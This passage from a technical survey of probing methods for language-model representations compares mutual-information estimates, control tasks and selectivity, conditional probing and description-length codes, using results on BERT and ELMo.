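where H(*T*|*R*) is the uncertainty about the tag *T* that remains when the vector *R* is known. Mutual information is H(*T*) − H(*T*|*R*), and the KL divergence is never negative, so

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − cross-entropy

The uncertainty about English tags is 3.61 bits, and Pimentel and colleagues' best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would have shown only that they contain at least 3.11 bits. Improving the probe brings the estimate closer to the true value, whether one calls the improvement learning the task or extracting information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore reject Hewitt and Liang's choice between the two as a false dichotomy.

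They also ask why probes should be penalized for memorizing, since people learn much of a language, such as its vocabulary, by memorizing it. This is a fair point about language, but it does not explain where the information behind a probe's predictions came from.

Hewitt and Liang used the MLP's mistakes on names such as "Environmental Systems Co." to illustrate what can go wrong with an unselective probe. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe misinterprets the representation less often overall. For part of speech, though, the MLP's advantage on ELMo1 was only 0.1 points, which is too small to show that the MLP more accurately reflects how ELMo represents grammar.

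### When the best probe still gives an impossible answer

Pimentel and colleagues followed their own advice by training 50 MLPs for each estimate, with different sizes and dropout settings, and keeping the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word type the same vector in every sentence. The table shows four of their eleven languages. The gain is how many more bits the probe extracted from BERT than from fastText.

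| Language | Cross-entropy with BERT | Cross-entropy with fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. In theory, it can't be negative if each BERT vector identifies its word, because one could then look up the word's fastText vector, so BERT must contain at least as much information as fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, which left a larger KL divergence for BERT than for fastText. In Turkish, the difference between the two divergences must be at least 0.13 bits.

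These results weaken the case for ignoring the probe's limits. Even the best of 50 probes estimated the mutual information too poorly to rank the two representations correctly. The results depended on how easily a probe could learn from each representation, which mutual information does not measure. Pimentel and colleagues recognize this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

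### Information that a probe can use

Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection in their paper on conditional probing: "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, because mutual information does not account for the effort of decryption. Likewise, a code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number contains as much information about grammar as BERT's vectors do, even though BERT's vectors are far more useful.

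*V*-information is an alternative to mutual information that counts only the information a chosen family of functions *V* can extract. If *V* contains all functions, it equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear probes, it measures the information a linear probe can use. Unlike mutual information, *V*-information can increase through computation, such as when a message is decrypted.

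This framework also makes control accuracy easier to interpret, as an indication of how well a given family of probes can use the word identity in a representation. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and they do not argue that any one family is correct.

Pimentel and Cotterell, who both helped make the original objection, revised their approach in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They point out that mutual information assumes knowledge of the true probabilities, which no probe has, and that with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using a pretrained network at all. They instead measure how much a learner can extract after seeing a limited number of labelled examples. By this measure, processing a sentence can add information, and a representation can even make the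 learner do worse. With very few examples, learners that used BERT's large vectors overfitted and did worse than a simple estimate of how common each label is.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The test uses a map between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables. Under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily powerful map can match any network to any algorithm, which makes the test meaningless. The proof does not concern probes, but it supports the view that a powerful tool can find structure in a network only because the tool's complexity was not limited.

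### An argument that the two controls are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with Pimentel and colleagues' own mathematics. They write the cross-entropy of a probe as

cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL

The uncertainty H(*T*) is the same for every probe and representation, so cross-entropy can be low either because the vectors contain a lot of information about the tags or because the probe has a small KL divergence. Zhu and Rudzicz equate a small KL divergence with learning the task.

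The equation is correct, but it does not separate the network's contribution from the probe's. All lossless representations of a sentence contain the same information about its tags, so any difference in cross-entropy between them has to come from the KL term. Like control accuracy, that term depends on both the network and the probe. It is small when the probe is powerful, but also when the network has made the tags easy to read.

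Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity is equivalent to the control function, the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues had proposed. A control task replaces only the labels, while a control function replaces only the vectors, for example with fastText vectors, which ignore context. The difference between the cross-entropies with the original and replaced vectors is the information gain, which the table gives for BERT and fastText.

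To compare the two methods, Zhu and Rudzicz express selectivity in bits. A lower cross-entropy is better, so the subtraction runs the other way:

selectivity in bits = control cross-entropy − real cross-entropy

If *C* is the control label, the equation for cross-entropy turns this into

H(*C*) − I(*C*; *R*) + KL(control) − H(*T*) + I(*T*; *R*) − KL(real)

Zhu and Rudzicz treat H(*C*) and H(*T*) as constants. They also assume that the random label is independent of the vector, which makes I(*C*; *R*) zero. Selectivity is then the sum of the mutual information I(*T*; *R*), a constant and an error of KL(control) − KL(real). The information gain has an error of the same form, so they call the two methods equivalent. Belinkov repeats this conclusion in his survey, describing the criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

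### What changes when the vector reveals the word

The independence assumption is wrong for control tasks with one label per word type. Once the researcher has randomly assigned the labels, the word type determines the label. If the vector determines the word type, it also determines the label. Pimentel and colleagues' own framework includes a function that maps each vector to its word type.

The experiments also rule out that the labels are independent of the vectors. If they were, no probe could do better than guessing the most common label, but on ELMo1 the linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random labels and MLP-1 predicted 92.8%. The labels would be independent if every token had its own random label, but Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to avoid that.

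Without the assumption, the derivation gives a different result. The vector leaves no uncertainty about the control label, so H(*C*|*R*) = 0 and the control cross-entropy consists only of the probe's error:

control cross-entropy = KL(control)

real cross-entropy = H(*T*|*R*) + KL(real)

selectivity in bits = KL(control) − KL(real) − H(*T*|*R*)

An ideal probe adds no error of its own, so both KL terms are zero and its selectivity is −H(*T*|*R*). This is zero if the vector fully determines the tag, and negative otherwise. Selectivity can be positive only if the probe's KL term on the control task is larger than its cross-entropy on the real task. A better probe can lower selectivity toward zero or below it, so selectivity does not become a better estimate of the information in the vectors as the probe improves.

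The ideal probe in this formula has the whole lookup table, including the labels of words that never occurred in its training data. A real probe cannot learn those labels. If 2.9% of test tokens are such words and each adds about 3.6 bits, the average control cross-entropy cannot fall below about 0.1 bits. This raises the limit slightly but does not change the conclusion.

Unlike selectivity, the information gain is never negative for ideal probes and a control function that keeps only the word type *W*. It equals H(*T*|*W*) − H(*T*|*R*). For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits from the word type alone and 0.23 bits from BERT. If these were the exact entropies, an ideal probe would have an information gain of 0.41 bits and a selectivity of −0.23 bits.

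For real probes, the two measures differ by

information gain − selectivity in bits = H(*T*|*W*) + KL(function) − KL(control)

where KL(function) is the probe's error when it predicts real tags from the replaced vectors. The first term is the same for every probe. The measures would therefore rank probes identically only if the difference between the two KL terms never changed. There is no reason to expect this. KL(control) is large for a probe that cannot store thousands of arbitrary labels, while the same probe may have little trouble learning real tags from fastText vectors, which tend to be similar for words with similar uses.

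### How closely the rankings agree

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria experimentally, using their sweep of more than 10,000 settings for probes on multilingual BERT. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no tendency either way. Their main comparison was between selectivity measured in accuracy and information gain measured in cross-entropy. As baselines, they correlated the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion.

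| Language | Selectivity and information gain | Selectivity, accuracy and cross-entropy | Information gain, accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

All nine correlations are weak, although Zhu and Rudzicz say that the two criteria "highly agree" because their correlations are about as high as the baselines, which they call very strong. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that the two criteria rank a random pair of probes in the same order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The figure for French would be about 53%.

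The low baselines are themselves a problem. Selectivity in accuracy and selectivity in cross-entropy are supposed to measure the same thing, but their rankings have almost nothing in common. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity using accuracy, while the equivalence argument concerns cross-entropy, so even a correct proof would establish little about selectivity as they define it.

Some agreement between the two criteria is also to be expected, because both compare a control result with the same probe's performance on the same real task. A probe that fails to learn the real tags will tend to score badly on both, even if the two controls measure unrelated things.

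The correlations may underestimate how well the criteria agree on good probes, because the sweep included very low learning rates and very short training runs, and badly trained probes can have erratic cross-entropies. A fairer test would compare only probes with high accuracy on the real task. In Zhu and Rudzicz's plots, both criteria favour similar sizes and amounts of weight decay. That supports using either one as a rough guide, but they may still lead a researcher to select different probes.

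## Measuring the cost of memorizing with description length

Voita and Titov keep Hewitt and Liang's control task but replace accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has only the representations. This number also reflects how complex the probe is, so a probe that predicts well by storing a long table of words needs more bits than one that predicts equally well from a simple rule.

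### Sending tags to someone who has only the vectors

Suppose Alice has the vectors of all the words in a text and their part-of-speech tags. Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. In the uniform code, they ignore the vectors and treat all 45 tags as equally likely, so each tag takes log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits. Sending the tags for the 950,028 training tokens of the Penn Treebank this way takes about 5.2 million bits, or 5,095 kilobits of 1,024 bits each.

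A probe makes the message shorter. If Alice and Bob both have a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of *p*, they can use a code in which that tag costs −log₂ *p* bits. A tag with a probability of 0.99, for example, costs only about 0.014 bits. Over the whole text,

data cost = −Σ log₂ *p*(tag | vector)

which is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the tokens instead of averaged.

However, Bob doesn't have the probe and can't train one without the tags, so Alice has to send it too. MLP-2 has 2.07 million weights, and sending them as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 66 million bits, about 13 times as many as the uniform code. Voita and Titov use two more compact methods, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) had applied to image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

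### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends each weight only as precisely as necessary. She and Bob first agree on a prior *α*, a probability distribution over the weights that they choose before seeing any tags. Training then produces a second distribution, *β*, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others. The code length is

variational code = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(tag | vector)]

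where E is the average over weights drawn from *β*. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the data cost. A weight costs nothing if its distribution is the same as in the prior. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, a weight near zero costs about 5.9 bits if *β* is 100 times narrower than the prior. Since training minimizes the sum of both terms, precision in a weight is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the tags than it costs. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole hidden units, so training also prunes the probe.

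### The online code, with a small example

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its initial weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first small block of tags with the uniform code, and both of them train a probe on it. Their probes are identical, so Alice can use hers to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags:

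online code = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(tags *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

Here *K* is the number of possible tags, *t*ᵢ is the number of tags sent by the end of block *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on those tags. The sum runs over all blocks but the last, since each probe encodes the next block. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data. Each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the amount sent so far, until Bob has all the tags.

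The table shows an invented example with 16 tokens and four possible labels. The uniform code would take 32 bits.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label, real | Bits, real | Bits per label, control | Bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing (uniform code) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
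| Total | | | 10 | | 22 |

Suppose that after training on all 16 labels, both probes need 0.25 bits per label, or 4 bits for the whole set. They now predict equally well, but the online code for the control task is 12 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly. Voita and Titov subtract the 4 bits from each online code and interpret the remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which is 6 for the real task and 18 for the control task.

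This interpretation was originally only an intuition, because all the bits in the online code encode labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) that the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. Their proof covers models that fit their training labels almost perfectly, which a part-of-speech probe on ELMo's lowest layer cannot do because tokens with the same vector sometimes have different tags.

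### Results on the 2019 data

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's data with the default MLP-2 probe. Layer 0 is ELMo's character-based layer. Accuracies are for the test set, and code lengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / control | Selectivity | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | −2.6 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
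| ELMo1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 5.6 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| ELMo2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 7.9 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

For ELMo1, the variational code takes about 0.09 bits per token for real tags and 0.51 for random labels. The two tasks look much more alike when measured by accuracy, at 97.5% and 91.9%.

At layer 0, selectivity is negative, meaning the probe predicts the random labels more accurately than the real ones. Both codes are still longer for the control task, because the probe needs a table that takes more bits to describe. Control codes are at least twice as long as real ones for ELMo1 and ELMo2, but at layer 0 they are only 1.6 times as long by the variational method and 1.7 times by the online method, so Voita and Titov's statement that control codes are at least twice as long does not hold for that layer.

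They repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. At layer 0, control accuracy was higher than real accuracy in every setting except the two with 50 units. Both codes were longer for the control task in all ten settings.

Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong in those eight cases, but it is misleading only as a guide to which labels follow a pattern in the vectors. It correctly shows which labels are easier to predict from a vector that identifies only the word.

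They also describe description length as stable across settings. This holds for the real task, where the variational code at layer 0 was always between 159 and 163 kilobits, but the control codes varied much more. For ELMo1, the online control code ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, so the gap between the control and real codes still depends on the probe.

### How much memorization a short code rules out

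The control code is long partly because its labels are random. Blier and Ollivier proved that no code can reliably compress random labels, and the same reasoning applies to a table that assigns a random label to each word. Alice has to send every entry, whatever the representation. If each label carries about 4 bits (an illustrative figure), the table takes at least 93 kilobits for a vocabulary of 23,815 words and at least 176 for one of 45,000. The whole real-task code for ELMo1 is 85 kilobits, so the control code for this layer was bound to be longer.

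85 kilobits would not have been enough to store an arbitrary tag for every word in the vocabulary, so the probe must have relied largely on regularities that many words share. This result is more useful than telling the two tasks apart, because we already know which one has random labels.

This does not rule out memorization of common words. At 4 bits per word, a table of the 100 most common words takes only 400 bits, though these words make up about half of all tokens in English text. A probe could memorize them all with hardly any effect on its description length.

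Word identity also remains a problem when comparing layers. For part of speech, ELMo1 has a clearly shorter code than ELMo2 (85 versus 103 kilobits), and its code was shorter with all five random seeds that Voita and Titov tried. Accuracy was higher for ELMo1 with one seed (97.48 versus 97.31) and for ELMo2 with another (97.48 versus 97.38). But the control code is also shorter for ELMo1, so easier access to word identity may explain some of its lead in code length. Subtracting the real code from the control code would not solve this. The difference is 385 kilobits for ELMo1 and 509 for ELMo2, so ELMo2 would rank first, as it does by selectivity.

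### Small probes for real tags and large ones for random labels

Probes trained with the variational code started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table shows how many inputs and units in each layer remained after pruning.

| Layer and task | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, real | 406 | 33 | 49 | 93.5 |
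| Layer 0, control | 427 | 214 | 137 | 96.3 |
| ELMo1, real | 664 | 55 | 35 | 97.7 |
| ELMo1, control | 824 | 272 | 260 | 92.2 |
| ELMo2, real | 750 | 75 | 41 | 97.3 |
| ELMo2, control | 815 | 308 | 481 | 88.7 |

For ELMo1, the pruned probe has about 40,000 weights for real tags and 307,000 for random labels. Hewitt and Liang had to try several hidden sizes to find small probes, whereas here training produces them. But pruning does not find the smallest probe that works. Hewitt and Liang's MLP-2 reached 97.2% on the development set with only ten units in each hidden layer.

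Voita and Titov connect both codes to limits that earlier researchers set by hand. Restricting a probe's size indirectly limits the probe cost in the variational code. Training on fewer sentences tests how quickly a probe learns, which the online code measures over the whole range of training sizes. They argue that both approaches reflect the strength of the regularity that links vectors to labels, and the two codes' similar results on part of speech support this.

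The online and variational codes do not always agree. Voita and Titov also compared a trained ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. In coreference, a probe was more accurate on the trained second layer than on the random one, as expected (92.2% versus 90.4%). The online code was also shorter for the trained layer (55 versus 65 kilobits), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random layer (54.3 versus 56.8 kilobits).

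### The choice of prior and the amount of data

Pimentel and colleagues object that the variational code depends on the prior, which the researcher chooses. A researcher can "hack" the prior to make certain probes look simple. In an extreme case, a prior that gave one probe a probability of 1/2 would let Alice send that probe with a single bit, however many weights it had.

Blier and Ollivier's results are somewhat reassuring, because they got similar code lengths with several priors on image classifiers. But their variational codes compressed poorly in general. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the variational code took 22.2 kilobits and the online code took 4.1. Blier and Ollivier could not fully explain the difference. Voita and Titov suspect the particular variational method is responsible, since their own variational and online codes gave similar lengths. Voita and Titov varied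 the size of their probes but not the prior, so their experiments do not answer the objection.

The online code is the safer choice because it needs no prior over weights. It also works with an ordinary probe, while the variational code requires a different kind of network and loss function. The online code still depends on other decisions, including the initial weights, the training procedure and the order of the data.

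Another objection to both codes is that description length depends on the size of the dataset, and the ranking of representations can change with it. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* and demonstrated it with the same part-of-speech task. The code lengths below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

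| Labelled tokens | Layer 0 | ELMo1 | ELMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 is best with 461 tokens and worst with 474,838. With little data, a simple association between words and tags is probably easiest to learn, and context becomes an advantage only with more data.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss *ε* in advance and adding up only the loss above it:

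surplus description length = Σ max(0, loss after *i* examples − *ε*)

Once the probe reaches the target, more data no longer changes the result. With a target of 0.1 nats per token, the surplus was 2,765 nats for ELMo1 and 7,070 for ELMo2. The probe on layer 0 never reached the target, so we know only that its surplus exceeds 40,882 nats. With 461 tokens, no layer reached the target, and the method shows that there isn't enough data to identify the best layer. The researcher must choose the target, *ε*, but this choice is easier to explain than an arbitrary dataset size.

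### What conditional probing answers

Neither selectivity nor description length directly measures what a representation contributes beyond word identity. Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues used to compare ELMo's layers, does. In the language of *V*-information, its score is

I(*R* → *T* | *B*) = H(*T* | *B*) − H(*T* | *B*, *R*)

where *T* is the tag, *B* is the baseline that both probes receive, such as the word, and *R* is the representation that only one of them receives. Each H is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the chosen family can reach with those inputs.

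In the earlier toy language, the word *a* is a Q or an R, the word *b* is a Q or an S, and the network outputs M for every Q and N for everything else.

| Probe's input | Best accuracy | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.5 bits |
| Word | 50% | 1 bit |
| Symbol | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| Word and symbol | 100% | 0 bits |

The usual comparison subtracts the result for the word from the result for the symbol and attributes 0.5 bits to the network. This is too low because it penalizes the symbol for lacking information that the word already provides. The conditional score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally common symbols.

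Selectivity would not help here. If the network's vector contained both the word and the symbol, a probe could reach 100% accuracy on both the real task and the control task. Its selectivity would then be zero, but the conditional score would still be one bit.

Conditional probing removes only the baseline that the researcher specifies. It does not measure how much a probe memorizes or how many labelled examples the probe needs, so Hewitt and colleagues see it as complementary to description length and note that the two can be combined. The combined method would measure how many fewer bits Alice has to send when Bob has the representation as well as the word vector.

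Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the score that simple inputs allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. A probe's result is the share of the distance between them that it covers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, small transformers combined the results of several scientific studies. When Garg changed the kind of data, the conditional gain in *R*² fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the new data contained less information to recover. The distance between floor and ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain stayed at about 95% of that distance, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation had become worse.

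Garg also rechecked published probes. One of them reads the colour of each square from Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe was 74% accurate, but a baseline that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored later flips, reached 80%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead of colours, the linear probe scored 99% and the baseline 81%. Only the second result is good evidence that the network tracks flips.

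### Which measures recent studies use

Selectivity remains in common use. Wang and colleagues made it their main measure in November 2026, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports it for every probe. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies the original control, with one random tag per word type, to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a small number of active features. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) cites Voita and Titov for the problem with accuracy but uses control tasks and selectivity to address it. One likely reason selectivity remains common is that it requires only one more training run, with different labels.

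Other studies have adopted description length. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to study how language models encode gender. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to probe for the sound features of letters and reports a compression score, the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code.

Compression scores need their own baseline because uneven label frequencies can raise them. If one of three labels covers 90% of the examples and the others cover 5% each, a code that doesn't use the vectors can average 0.57 bits per label, while the uniform code takes 1.58. The compression score is then 2.8 without any information from the representation. Comparing the online code with one based on label frequencies would account for this effect.

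Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, combine description length with random labels. They fed pure waves to Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series, and trained probes to tell whether the frequency was high or low. In the model's four decoder blocks, the online code for real labels was a small fraction of the length of the uniform code. The online code for random labels was at least as long as the uniform code, which they take as confirmation that the probe is selective.

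However, they drew a new random label for every example. Blier and Ollivier's proof implies that practically no code can compress such labels, so the control would have given this result with almost any probe. Labels drawn once per word type can be compressed, and at layer 0 of ELMo, Voita and Titov's probe reduced them to about a nineteenth of the uniform code's length. In the Chronos experiment, a frequency corresponds to a word type, and each frequency occurs many times with the wave starting at different points. Giving each frequency one random label would show how well the probe can memorize individual frequencies.
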